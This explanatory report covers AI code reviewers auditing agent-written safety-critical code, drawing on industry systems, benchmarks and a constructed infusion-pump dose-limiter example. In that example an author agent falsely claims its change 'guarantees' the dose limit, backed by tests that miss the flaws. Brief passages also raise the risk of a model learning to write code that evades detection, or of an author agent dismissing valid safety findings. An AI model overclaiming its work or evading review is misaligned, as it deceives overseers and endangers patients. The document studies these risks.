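# Using AI reviewers to audit safety-critical code written by AI agents

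## What is being reviewed, by whom, and against what

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change to a program before it goes into use. For most of the history of software, the author and reviewer were both people. Now an AI agent often writes the change, and another AI model often reviews it. A missed defect in much ordinary software requires little more than another fix, but in an aircraft or a medical device it can kill someone, so a reviewer that is good enough for a shopping site may not be good enough for those systems.

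### How review works, and how AI entered it

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) dates the first rigorous form of review to 1976, when Michael Fagan introduced inspections. Small teams met in person, worked through the code with written checklists, and approved it only after verifying every correction. Fagan reported that inspections could find most errors before testing began, in some cases up to 80%. But the meetings were slow, and later research found that inspectors spotted most defects while preparing alone. Review then became lighter, with open-source programmers emailing their edits to one another. After the code-hosting site GitHub launched in 2008, the pull request became the usual form.

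A pull request contains a change, which is a set of edits that an author proposes for a codebase, and a written description. Reviewers mostly look at the diff, which lists the lines added and removed, without the rest of the codebase. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle, in which reviewers comment on particular lines, the author revises, and the reviewers then accept or reject the change. Many projects also set gates, which are rules that a change must satisfy before anyone may merge it into the codebase or deploy it. A common gate is that every test passes and one other person approves.

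A coding agent is a language model that can open and edit files, run the program and its tests, and act on the results, sometimes for hours. The author agent is the one that wrote the change under review. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models had written more than 80% of the code it was merging in May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025.

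Anthropic sells a coding agent and is not a typical firm. JetBrains (2026), which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 and found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly. In results from the same survey, published in JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), developers estimated that agents had written an average of about 47% of their last month's code outright. These shares are self-reported in broad bands, and the averages for agent-written, AI-assisted and manual code add up to more than 100%. Programmers who work mainly in C and C++, the languages of much embedded control software, still wrote the most code by hand, 38% on average. The software in a brake controller therefore probably contains less agent-written code than the 47% average, at least for now.

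Agents produce code faster than people can read it. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) counted 51% more changes per developer than a year earlier, with each change about twice as long. They attributed over 80% of the increase to agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times, using a dataset of 718 firms. Agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but they found no significant rise in finished work. They attributed the gap to review, because reviews took longer and reviewers sent more changes back for revision.

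People also seem to read code less closely than they used to. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracks human review comments in open-source AI research projects. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on changes made with AI, and to 46% on other changes. Some of that drop may be harmless, since automated tools now raise many small points first. But when Newman and colleagues asked developers how often they reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted to, 47% said it now happened more often, and only 19% said less often.

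Companies brought in AI reviewers to reduce this queue. An AI reviewer is a language model, with or without tools, that inspects a change and reports defects or gives a verdict. Newman and colleagues found that, of 2,590 developers at one large software company, 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on a change they were reviewing, and 82% had used AI for review themselves. Most thought it improved the quality and speed of their reviews, but those who used it reported no less trouble keeping up with the volume.

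At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge. Meta goes further and merges some changes without a human reviewer. According to Adams and colleagues, most agent-written changes merged this way must have a low enough statistical risk score and be accepted by an AI reviewer with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk, such as a suspected logic error, rules out automatic acceptance. Meta sends higher-risk changes to people, so its experience provides little evidence about safety-critical code.

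LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, and 47% said their organizations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* (Kerner, 2026) reported the results in November 2026. The figure is rough because the sample is small and the survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells an AI reviewer.

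That finding is also easy to overinterpret, because 82% of respondents in the same survey said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. Many of these organizations must therefore be using the agent's review in addition to a human one. The human review may be shallow, though. In the survey, 58% said that reviewers understand what a change is meant to do but not every detail, and another 11% said that reviewers mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Where organizations rely on the agent's review instead, the arrangement is hard to reconcile with safety standards that call for independence between author and verifier.

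### Safety-critical code

Safety-critical code is code whose failure can cause serious harm. The familiar kind controls machines, for example by moving an aircraft's control surfaces, applying a car's brakes or setting the rate of a medical pump. Other safety-critical code limits what software, including AI systems, may do. Examples include a check that refuses an agent's request to delete a hospital's records and a switch that cuts a program off from the network.

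Code can be safety-critical without directly causing harm. NASA includes software that controls or mitigates a hazard, and software that detects and corrects a dangerous state. Engineers must trace the classification to a hazard analysis, a study of how the whole system could do damage, so the same routine may be safety-critical in one product but not in another. NASA also requires safety-critical software to run prerequisite checks before it executes a safety-critical command.

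When protective code of this sort is broken, usually nothing visible happens until someone needs it. For example, a pump with a broken dose limiter works normally for every patient whose doses stay under the limit.

### A constructed example: the dose limiter

The following example is constructed. No such pump exists, and the defects are deliberate.

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein. It has two modes: a continuous infusion that a clinician programs, and on-demand doses that the patient triggers with a button. The rule is that the patient may receive at most 10 mg in any 60 minutes. A hospital supplier asks a coding agent to add a limiter that enforces the rule. The agent submits a change with this diff, somewhat simplified, in which a plus marks an added line and a minus a removed one:

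```
+ class DoseLimiter:
+     def allow(self, mg, now):
+         if clock_hour(now) != self.hour:
+             self.hour = clock_hour(now)
+             self.total = 0
+         granted = min(mg, 10 - self.total)
+         self.total = self.total + granted
+         return granted

  def continuous_infusion(mg, now):
-     motor.deliver(mg)
+     motor.deliver(limiter.allow(mg, now))
```

The limiter keeps a running total. For each delivery, it allows as much of the requested amount as fits under 10 mg and adds that to the total. The total resets to zero when a new clock hour starts. The last lines route the continuous infusion through the limiter.

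The agent never did the same for on-demand doses. The function that handles the patient's button still drives the motor directly, and it does not appear in the diff because the agent did not change it. This is a missing integration, which means that code exists and may work on its own, but the system does not call, register or configure it where it is needed. A patient can receive 10 mg by continuous infusion and another 10 mg from the button within the same hour, while the limiter's total is only 10 mg.

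The limiter also counts by clock hour. If the infusion delivers 10 mg at 10:59 and 10 mg at 11:01, the limiter allows both, and the patient receives 20 mg in two minutes.

The agent writes in the description that the change "guarantees" that the pump never exceeds 10 mg in any 60 minutes, and that all tests pass. The tests do pass, but the guarantee is an overclaim, a statement about the code or the work done on it that goes beyond the evidence. The agent's tests call the limiter directly, never through either of the pump's two modes, and each test stays within one clock hour. One test requests 6 mg at 10:10 and another 6 mg at 10:40, and passes because the limiter grants 6 mg and then 4 mg.

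### What the reviewer compares the code with

To call any of this a defect, a reviewer needs a standard that does not come from the code. A specification is such a standard: a statement, independent of the code, of what the code must do. For the limiter it fits in a line. Write D(s, t) for the milligrams that the pump delivers, in either mode, after time s and up to time t, with time in minutes. The specification requires that

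D(t − 60, t) ≤ 10 for every moment t.

The agent's code enforces a weaker limit, which restricts only the continuous infusion, to 10 mg per clock hour. A 60-minute window can overlap two clock hours, so a patient can receive up to 20 mg within 60 minutes from the continuous infusion alone. The limiter does not restrict doses triggered by the button.

The rule is also a safety property, a statement that some harmful event never happens. A device needs more than safety properties. A pump that delivers nothing stays within the limit, so a full specification would also require it to deliver the prescribed dose.

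An invariant is a condition that must hold in every state the system can reach, where a state is everything the system stores at one moment. If the pump stored each delivery of the last 60 minutes, the safety property would become an invariant that the deliveries in that record never add up to more than 10 mg. The agent's limiter stores only the current hour and one total. By 11:01 it has discarded any record of a delivery at 10:59, so fixing it requires storing more data, not just making a small correction to the arithmetic.

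Tests also need a standard, called an oracle, to determine whether an observed output is right. An oracle can be an expected value, a reference program or a stated property. In the test above, the oracle is the pair of expected values, 6 and 4, and it is correct. The problem is the choice of inputs, since the clock-hour rule and the 60-minute rule give the same answer on all of them. A test at 10:59 and 11:01 would distinguish the two rules, but only if its expected values came from the specification. If the agent had derived them from its own clock-hour reading, it would have expected 10 and 10, and that test would also have passed.

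A careful reviewer with only the diff and the description can find the clock-hour error, because the description states the 60-minute rule and the diff shows the reset. To establish that the button bypasses the limiter, the reviewer also has to read code that the author agent didn't change.

### Counting a reviewer's mistakes

A reviewer can let a bad change through or stop a good one. In another made-up example, an AI reviewer judges 1,000 changes, of which 100 are defective.

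| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective changes | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Correct changes | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of defective changes that a check accepts, here 20 of 100, or 20%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct changes that it rejects, here 90 of 900, or 10%.

Recall and precision are based on defects and reports rather than whole changes. Recall is the share of real defects that the reviewer reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are real defects. If each defective change has exactly one defect, and each rejection consists of one report that names the defect where there is one, then the reviewer reports 80 of 100 defects, a recall of 80%. Of its 170 reports, 80 are real defects, a precision of 47%.

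Precision depends heavily on how often the author's changes are defective. If only 10 of the 1,000 changes are defective and the reviewer's two error rates stay the same, the reviewer catches 8 of the defective changes and rejects 99 correct ones, so precision drops below 8%. An engineer would have to work through 107 rejections to find 8 real problems, and might well stop reading them carefully.

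When a change has several defects, a reviewer can avoid a false acceptance and still have low recall. The pump change has three defects, counting the overclaim. A reviewer that reports only the clock-hour error and rejects the change has made no false acceptance, but its recall on that change is one in three. If the author agent then fixes only the reported error, the button still bypasses the limiter when the change comes back for a second review.

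Calculating these rates requires establishing, independently of the reviewer's output, which changes were defective. Few organizations collect even the most obvious evidence. Kerner reports that 22% of respondents to the LeadDev survey said their organizations track defects that escape into production, and 24% said theirs track no code review metrics.

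## How an AI code reviewer works

An AI review usually has four stages. Software gathers material for the model to read, the model looks for possible defects, another step checks each one, and a filter selects which findings to show a person. Any of these stages can miss or discard a real defect, so a reviewer's recall depends on more than the model's ability to analyze code.

### From CriticGPT to a reviewer with tools

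Early AI reviewers had little of this machinery. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that received a question and ChatGPT's answer and commented on quoted parts of the answer. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), CriticGPT was meant to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers for its training.

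To train CriticGPT, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. The same contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, which was easier because they knew what was wrong with it. A second model learned to predict the ratings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that this model scored highly. It caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example.

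CriticGPT, a model that McAleese and colleagues trained to review code, reported imaginary bugs more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs but also contained more false claims. The researchers added a search procedure that generated several critiques and picked one, with an adjustable bonus for each extra comment. Raising the bonus increased recall and lowered precision. The researchers did not know which setting was best for training.

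CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code and could not open other files, so it would have missed the button that bypasses the pump's limiter.

By December 2025, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had a built-in reviewer that could search the whole repository, meaning all the project's files, and run code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports how people judged the comments that different versions made on recent commits to popular open-source projects. GPT-5 with only the diff found many high-impact problems but also raised many false alarms. With repository access and the ability to run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training specifically for review improved the results further. OpenAI reported the effects of repository access and running code together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

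It makes sense that context would improve both recall and precision. A reviewer with only the diff often has to guess, for example, whether a function can receive an empty value, and a wrong guess may cause a false alarm or a missed crash. With the repository, it can check the code that calls the function.

### What the model is given

Even a reviewer with access to everything starts with only a selection of the material. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes in unusual detail how one internet infrastructure company makes that selection. The company's software first removes files that it treats as noise, including copies of third-party code, most generated files, and lock files, which record the exact version of each library a program uses. This saves money, but a new library version can change how a product behaves, and the AI reviewers may not see a change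 that appears only in a lock file.

The software then decides how thorough the review should be. A change counts as trivial if it has at most ten lines across at most 20 files, and it gets one general reviewer and a coordinator that runs on a cheaper model than usual. Larger changes get more reviewers, and a change to any file whose path suggests security gets all of them. The limiter's diff has ten added and removed lines in total, so it would count as trivial if it came without its tests and its file path didn't suggest security.

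The number of lines changed is a poor guide to how dangerous a change is. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a one-line change to a production service that looked routine but would have broken the service's authentication. A safety project would do better to base the depth of review on its hazard analysis.

The reviewer also needs information about what the code is supposed to do. GitHub's Copilot code review reads linked issues (the written requests or bug reports behind a change) and related pull requests. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, this helps it detect code that looks reasonable but doesn't match the project's requirements. Teams can also write rules for the reviewer in a file kept with the code. OpenAI gives the example of renaming a field in a service's responses, which looks like tidying up but breaks every client that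 still uses the old name.

The delivery company DoorDash found that general instruction files, written for people and agents who write code, were too noisy for review. *How DoorDash built an AI code reviewer engineers actually listen to* (Yarger and Rogal, 2026) describes separate sets of rules drawn partly from past reviews, internal discussions and outages. The system loads only the sets that apply to the code being changed. This keeps the model focused, but a relevant rule doesn't help if the system fails to load it.

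The reviewer will still lack some context. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said that a reviewer has to make some guesses because it does not have the developer's specific intentions and often lacks the full environment in which the code runs. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found that developers rejected 56.3% of the reviews from CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer. False positives accounted for 43.3% of the rejections, and objections to deliberate design trade-offs accounted for another 23.7%.

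A written specification removes some of this guesswork, as long as it doesn't come from the agent that wrote the code. If it does, the agent's misreading of a rule can carry over into the review, just as it can into a test.

### Forming and checking suspicions

GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* describes how a reviewer with search tools is meant to work. The model starts from the diff and identifies something specific to check, such as whether any other code relies on the old behavior. It then searches for matching file names or text and opens only the lines it needs.

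GitHub learned the value of this order when it replaced Copilot's search tools with those from its general coding agent. In tests, reviews became more expensive and caught fewer issues. The new tools' instructions had led the model to browse widely, and everything it opened stayed in its working context. After GitHub rewrote the instructions for review, the average cost fell to about 20% below that of the old system, without any drop in quality large enough to stop the release.

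Whether the reviewer finds the pump's defect depends largely on what it searches for. If it searches for uses of the new limiter, it finds the continuous infusion, which looks correct. If it searches for everything that drives the motor, it also finds the button, which bypasses the limiter. Both searches are quick, but a reviewer with access to all the relevant code can still miss the defect if it runs only the first.

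Developers disagree about how to divide this work. Cloudflare runs up to seven specialist reviewers, each with a narrow subject such as security or performance. DoorDash also began with specialists but dropped them because they caught mechanical errors, such as missing checks, but missed changes in one component that broke another. It then tried two general reviewers that each read the whole change, but they had to attend to too much at once. Its current system adds a "lead scout", a model that reads the diff and lists anything suspicious for the two deeper reviewers to investigate. Yarger and Rogal say that adding the scout mattered most. However, a defect the scout doesn't list may never get a close look.

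Most systems then test each suspected bug before reporting it. Anthropic's system checks it against how the code behaves, and DoorDash's has to try to disprove its own findings. GitHub's *New public preview features in Copilot code review* (2025) announced that Copilot would also use ESLint and CodeQL, conventional programs that analyze code by fixed rules. A reviewer that can run code can try to trigger the suspected failure.

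A reviewer can also test a suspicion by checking whether the model reaches it again. An early version of Bugbot, the reviewer from the coding-tool company Cursor, made eight passes over a change with the diff in a different order each time, and discarded any bug that it found in only one pass. A user quotes Cursor's description in the forum post *Bug bot efficiency*. Suppose each pass independently has a 20% chance of finding a subtle defect. The chance that at least one pass finds it is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%, but the chance that at least two do is only about 50%. Requiring two detections removes many one-off mistakes, but in this example it also discards the defect in two-fifths of the cases where at least one pass finds it.

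Time limits can have a similar effect. Cloudflare stops most specialists after five minutes. When a DoorDash reviewer reaches its first limit, the system instructs it to drop anything speculative and return only what it has verified. These limits control cost in ordinary use, but an auditor would want to see which investigations the reviewer left unfinished. DoorDash also had to add a check that stops the system from posting a clean result when the analysis has found problems.

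### From findings to comments and a verdict

The surviving findings go through a filter. At Cloudflare, the coordinator merges duplicates and removes false positives, minor complaints and speculation, reading the source code to check uncertain findings. Cloudflare also does some filtering earlier, by instructing its security reviewer to ignore theoretical risks that need unlikely preconditions, and not to suggest extra layers of defense when the main ones are adequate.

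Those instructions are sensible for a web company trying to avoid too many vague warnings, but much of safety engineering deals with unlikely conditions and backup defenses. The limiter's clock-hour error, for example, causes an overdose only when large deliveries fall on both sides of the hour, so a reviewer with similar instructions might well leave it out.

Default settings can hide other gaps. According to Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code*, the reviewer focuses on bugs that would break production and does not flag missing tests unless a team asks it to. In GitHub reviews, Codex reports only issues in its two highest priority classes, P0 and P1, according to OpenAI's documentation. The software company Atlassian uses, as its last filter, a small model trained on more than 50,000 comments to predict which ones lead to a code change. Such a filter removes vague comments, but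 it could also learn to suppress the kinds of correct warnings that developers habitually ignore.

Some AI reviewers, such as Anthropic's, only comment on a change, while others, such as Cloudflare's, can also approve or block it. Cloudflare's reviewer blocks any change with a critical finding but approves one with a few warnings if it finds no risk to production. A human reviewer can force approval by writing "break glass", which happened 288 times in the first month, on 0.6% of changes.

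The wording of the request also affects the verdict. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) found that asking six AI reviewers for an explanation and a fix along with the verdict raised their combined false alarm rate from 10.6% to 16.0%, with almost no change in false acceptances.

When the author revises the change, Cloudflare's system reviews it again, taking its earlier findings into account. It treats a finding as resolved if the developer replies "won't fix" or "acknowledged". That is reasonable when an engineer responsible for the code writes the reply. If an author agent can write it, the agent might dismiss a valid safety finding without fixing anything, so the gate should require a person to make that decision.

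### When a comment is worth posting

Developers have to decide how sure the reviewer should be before it posts a comment. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm.

P(correct) is the probability that the finding is right, and P(incorrect) is the probability that it is wrong. C_saved is the cost avoided by catching the defect, C_verification is the cost of having a person check the finding, and C_false alarm is the further damage from a wrong one, such as lost trust. A comment is worth posting if the result is above zero. Writing p for P(correct), that means

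p > (C_verification + C_false alarm) / (C_saved + C_false alarm).

The following figures are invented. The safety-critical project has higher checking costs because its engineers investigate each finding more thoroughly.

| | Ordinary project | Safety-critical project |
|---|---|---|
| Cost saved by catching the defect | $500 | $1,000,000 |
| Cost of checking the finding | $50 | $500 |
| Further cost of a false alarm | $50 | $500 |
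| Value of a comment with a 10% chance of being right | −$45 | $99,050 |
| Value of a comment with a 1% chance of being right | −$94.50 | $9,005 |
| Lowest probability worth posting | about 18% | about 0.1% |

A reviewer should not report a finding that is 10% likely to be right on the ordinary project, but it should report even a 1% finding on the safety-critical one. Engineers there would check about 100 such findings for each real defect, which would cost just under $100,000 in total and avoid a loss of $1 million.

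OpenAI and DoorDash both gave up some recall because people stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. Precision therefore has some value for safety too, since a reviewer catches nothing if everyone has muted it. Trębacz and colleagues say that teams should be able to adjust the balance between precision and recall through instructions, from reporting only the most certain and critical problems to sharing as many findings as possible. A better model can improve both at once, as GPT-5.1-Codex did compared with GPT-5.

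OpenAI's usual balance is probably wrong for a safety audit. An organization can require its engineers to work through every finding, so it has less need to win them over, and a missed defect may be far worse than many hours of checking. There is still a limit to how many weak suspicions the reviewer should report. The formula values each comment separately, so it leaves out the fatigue from repeated false alarms. The reviewer must also be able to tell a 1% suspicion from a 0.01% one, which is difficult. Where possible, it would make sense to confirm or rule out weak suspicions by running the code before a person sees them.

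Lowering the threshold also won't reveal defects that the reviewer missed entirely. To catch those, the reviewer needs better context, better questions or more time.

### Why a training reviewer is different

AI companies also use automated reviewers while training the models that write code. The reviewer helps score each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Trębacz and colleagues argue that this reviewer should be separate from the one developers use, because the two have different jobs.

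During training, no engineer has to read each false alarm, so the reviewer can be oversensitive and try to catch as many mistakes as possible. It can also use extra information about the task to determine what the code was meant to do. A deployed reviewer has to infer what the developer wanted from incomplete specifications, and its false alarms take up people's time.

Using one reviewer for both jobs can damage both. A model trained heavily to pass an oversensitive reviewer's checks may learn to write overly cautious or stylized code, which would frustrate users. Trębacz also warned in the talk that a model might learn to write code that avoids detection. The risk is more pressing at OpenAI because the Codex author and reviewer are the same underlying model.

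In some ways a safety audit is more like training than like everyday review. It should have a detailed specification, and it can tolerate more false alarms in return for higher recall. A commercial reviewer tuned for everyday use is therefore designed for different conditions from those of an audit.

### What deployment figures measure

By October 2025, Codex was reviewing more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. It commented on 36% of those written entirely by the cloud version of Codex. Of those comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both kinds of code, but acknowledge that they have no clean direct measure and that the two groups of changes may differ.

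The gap of seven percentage points is hard to interpret. The comments on agent-written code may be wrong more often, or the people responsible for that code may be less careful with it. Neither percentage includes defects the reviewer missed.

A separate OpenAI experiment measured recall more directly by testing whether a newer AI reviewer could find issues that an earlier one had found in OpenAI's own code and that people had confirmed. The team varied how much computation the newer reviewer could use. Even with little computation, it found a large share of the serious issues. But recall was consistently lower on code written by Codex than on human-written code, and it fell faster on Codex's code as the team reduced computation. Because an AI reviewer had already caught every issue in the test, the experiment provides no evidence about defects that such reviewers always miss. The results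 suggest that organizations should be wary of saving money by limiting the computation used to review safety-critical code written by agents.

Cheaper models carry a similar risk. Feng, Ling and colleagues trained a small bug-detection model, SWE-check, that matched Claude Opus 4.6 on tests resembling its training data but remained well behind Opus on tests that resembled it less. Much safety-critical control software is likely to differ from that training data too.

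Other companies have published results from their own systems. Uber runs its reviewer on more than 90% of its roughly 65,000 weekly code changes. Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* reports that the share of findings from Cursor's reviewer, Bugbot, that developers resolve before merging rose from 52% in July 2025 to 78%.

| Source | Design | Reported response to findings | Average cost and time per review |
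|---|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues (OpenAI) | One trained agent that can search the repository and run code | Authors changed code after 52.7% of comments | Not given |
| Cloudflare | Up to seven specialists and a coordinator | People overrode the system on 0.6% of changes | $1.19; median under 4 minutes |
| Yarger and Rogal (DoorDash) | A scout, two deeper reviewers and an attempt to disprove each finding | Engineers changed code after 60.2% of high and critical findings | About $3; about 7 minutes |
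| Anthropic | Parallel agents and a verification step | Engineers marked under 1% of findings as incorrect | $15–25; about 20 minutes |
| Uber | Separate steps to generate, filter, validate and deduplicate comments | Engineers addressed over 65% of comments | Not given |
| Zhao (Cursor) | Rules learned from developers' reactions | Developers resolved 78% of findings before merging | Not given |

These numbers can't be used to rank the systems, because each company counts something different. DoorDash counts only its more serious findings. Cursor used a language model to judge whether developers had addressed each comment, and by that method Codex scored 45% on public repositories, compared with OpenAI's own figure of 52.7%.

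A resolved comment is also weak evidence that a defect was fixed. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that a developer can apply a suggested edit or close a discussion without fixing the underlying problem. A developer can also ignore a correct finding. Trębacz described several Codex comments on code Trębacz had written that seemed wrong until an hour of close study showed they were right. Anthropic's figure of under 1% marked incorrect, on the other hand, may undercount bad comments, since engineers may not bother to mark every one.

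None of the figures in the table measures recall. Sashiko's developers came closer to measuring it by testing their AI reviewer for the Linux kernel on bugs that people had since identified. Sashiko found 53.6% of the bugs in a set based on 1,000 recent commits tagged as fixes. It missed nearly half, but it would have been a valuable addition because human reviewers had let all of those bugs through.

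## How many defects AI reviewers catch

Researchers measure how many defects a reviewer misses by testing it on code changes with known defects. They have built several collections of such changes, and results vary widely between them. On short programs with planted bugs, current models miss about 1% of the defective ones. On real pull requests, some reviewers missed about three quarters of the known bugs. Better models explain part of the gap, but more of it seems to come from which defects the researchers chose and how they knew about them.

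### Wrong patches that pass their tests

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) came closest to testing AI reviewers the way people now use them. In November 2026, the researchers had Claude models review 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. Each patch was meant to fix an issue from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues, and had passed the benchmark's own tests. The researchers used stronger tests called SWE-ABS, along with some corrections of their own, to classify 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct.

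The reviewer received the issue text and the repository with the patch applied. It could read files, run commands and write its own tests, but it had no internet access and could not see the official fix or the scoring tests. The researchers told it to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters. Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5, listed from largest to smallest, each reviewed every patch at three effort levels, which control how much work the model does before it answers. The researchers registered their plan for Opus in advance, but the Sonnet and Haiku results are exploratory.

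| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted, of 55 | Correct patches rejected, of 35 | Mean cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 2 | $0.044 |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 | $0.095 |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 | $0.023 |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 | $0.027 |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 | $0.047 |
| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 | $0.002 |
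| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 | $0.004 |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 | $0.008 |

All three models did better at high effort than at low, but even at the best setting the reviewer accepted 45% of the wrong patches. Opus caught 11 more wrong patches at medium effort than at low, but only one more at high than at medium. Sonnet and Haiku kept improving at high effort, and Haiku came fairly close to Opus for about a fifteenth of the price. The most expensive setting costs 12 cents a review, so a safety project has little reason to choose a cheaper one.

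Some low-effort approvals involved hardly any checking. Opus can skip its reasoning step, and it did so in 18 of its 70 low-effort approvals. Every review written without that step, by any model, ended in approval.

In other cases the reviewer found the defect and approved the patch anyway. Across all nine settings, the models accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews the written feedback named the defect. Language models classified the feedback and no person checked the results, so the count is approximate. At high effort, Opus reviewed 55 wrong patches and named the tested defect in 22 of the 30 it rejected and 14 of the 25 it accepted. So it found the defect in about 36 patches (65%) but rejected only 30 (55%). An organization that looks only at the verdict would miss the warnings in those 14 accepted patches.

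### What the review adds to the tests

Among agent-written Django patches that pass the original tests, about 16.7% fail the stronger ones. With no reviewer, then, 83.3% of the patches that go in are correct. Shen and colleagues calculated how far Opus at high effort would raise that share. For 1,000 incoming patches, the calculation goes like this:

- 833 are correct. Opus accepts 33 out of every 35, which is about 785.
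- 167 are wrong. Opus accepts 25 out of every 55, which is about 76.

The share of correct patches among those accepted is

785 / (785 + 76) ≈ 91.2%.

The reviewer rejects 91 of the 167 wrong patches, along with 48 correct ones. That is a good return for 12 cents a patch, but about one in eleven accepted patches is still wrong. The result also depends heavily on the author agent's error rate. If half of the incoming patches were wrong, only 67.5% of the patches the same reviewer accepted would be correct.

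### Doubts about the labels

Many of the 55 patches counted as wrong in these figures may have been correct. The stronger tests derive from the official fix, so they can check for behavior that the issue doesn't require. After the reviews, a Claude Opus 5.5 model judged whether each issue required the behavior checked by the failing test. It judged that the behavior was required for only 6 of the 55 patches, not required for 32, and unclear for 14. The other 3 had no failing test because the researchers had identified them by comparing the patch with the official fix.

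Opus at high effort accepted 17 of the 32 patches in the "no" group, some of them perhaps correctly, and only 1 of the 6 in the "yes" group. Without the 32 doubtful patches, its false acceptance rate falls from 57% at low effort to 35% at high effort, but with 23 patches left the improvement is no longer statistically clear. The true rate could well be lower than 45%, but six clear cases are too few to show how much lower, and the judge was one of the models being tested.

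The researchers also rechecked all 90 labels after collecting the reviews and changed 11. Under the original labels, Opus at high effort accepted 55% of the wrong patches. The researchers wrote down the rules for changing a label before rescoring, and they changed some labels from correct to wrong and others from wrong to correct. Both facts make it less likely that the corrections favored the reviewer.

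Opus had probably seen many of the official fixes in training. Given only the text of the issues, it reproduced 67% of the fixes' changed lines that weren't already in that text. Yet at high effort it accepted 57% of the wrong patches on issues whose fix it could recall completely, compared with 31% where it recalled only part. It may have compared the patch with the fix it remembered rather than with the issue, or the issues it remembered may have been harder. Either way, results on new private code could differ.

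Shen develops Trust My Bot, a system in which every set of changes an agent submits must pass an AI review gate, and Zhang is also a member of the project. Both have an interest in persuading people to use review gates, and the finding that no setting makes a strong gate goes against that interest.

### The same model on hardware code

Haiku 5.5 accepted at least half of the wrong Django patches at every effort level. In another November 2026 study, *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), the same model accepted only 3.5% of defective code. *RTLReviewBench* tested 12 models on Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Each of the 114 designs came with a specification, a correct module and a buggy one. Most of the buggy modules were real failures by code-writing models. The reviewer saw one module at a time and could not run it.

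Eleven of the 12 models accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, but their false alarm rates ranged from 2% to 59%. Together, the models rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times, the opposite of the pattern with the Django patches.

Several differences between the two tasks probably contribute. The Verilog modules in this collection are short and self-contained, and each has a specification that covers all of it, while the Django reviewer had a brief issue report and a large codebase. Every buggy Verilog module had also failed an ordinary simulation test, whereas every wrong Django patch had passed its tests. Bugs that pass tests are likely to be subtler than bugs that tests catch. Author agents usually run the tests before they submit a change, so most bugs that reach a reviewer have passed them, and the Django figures are the better guide to what a reviewer will miss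 at that stage.

Bugs that researchers plant seem even easier to catch. For 42 of the designs, Mahmud had both a real bug and an artificial one made by changing a single operation. The models missed the real bugs 28 times out of 504 (5.6%) and the artificial ones 9 times out of 504 (1.8%), possibly because the artificial change stands out, whereas a model-written bug is surrounded by code that the model generated to look right. High recall on inserted bugs, such as those in the CriticGPT experiments, may therefore overstate how well a reviewer catches real ones.

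This study also had faulty labels. In six of the original 120 pairs, the module labeled buggy was correct and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six pairs accounted for half of all the missed bugs, so leaving them in would have roughly doubled the measured miss rate.

A reviewer can also reject a defective module for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy modules but identified the defect in only 41% of them. Across all the models, though, 94% of correct rejections named the real defect. Wrong explanations still matter for an audit because they may lead the author agent to change harmless code and leave the bug in place.

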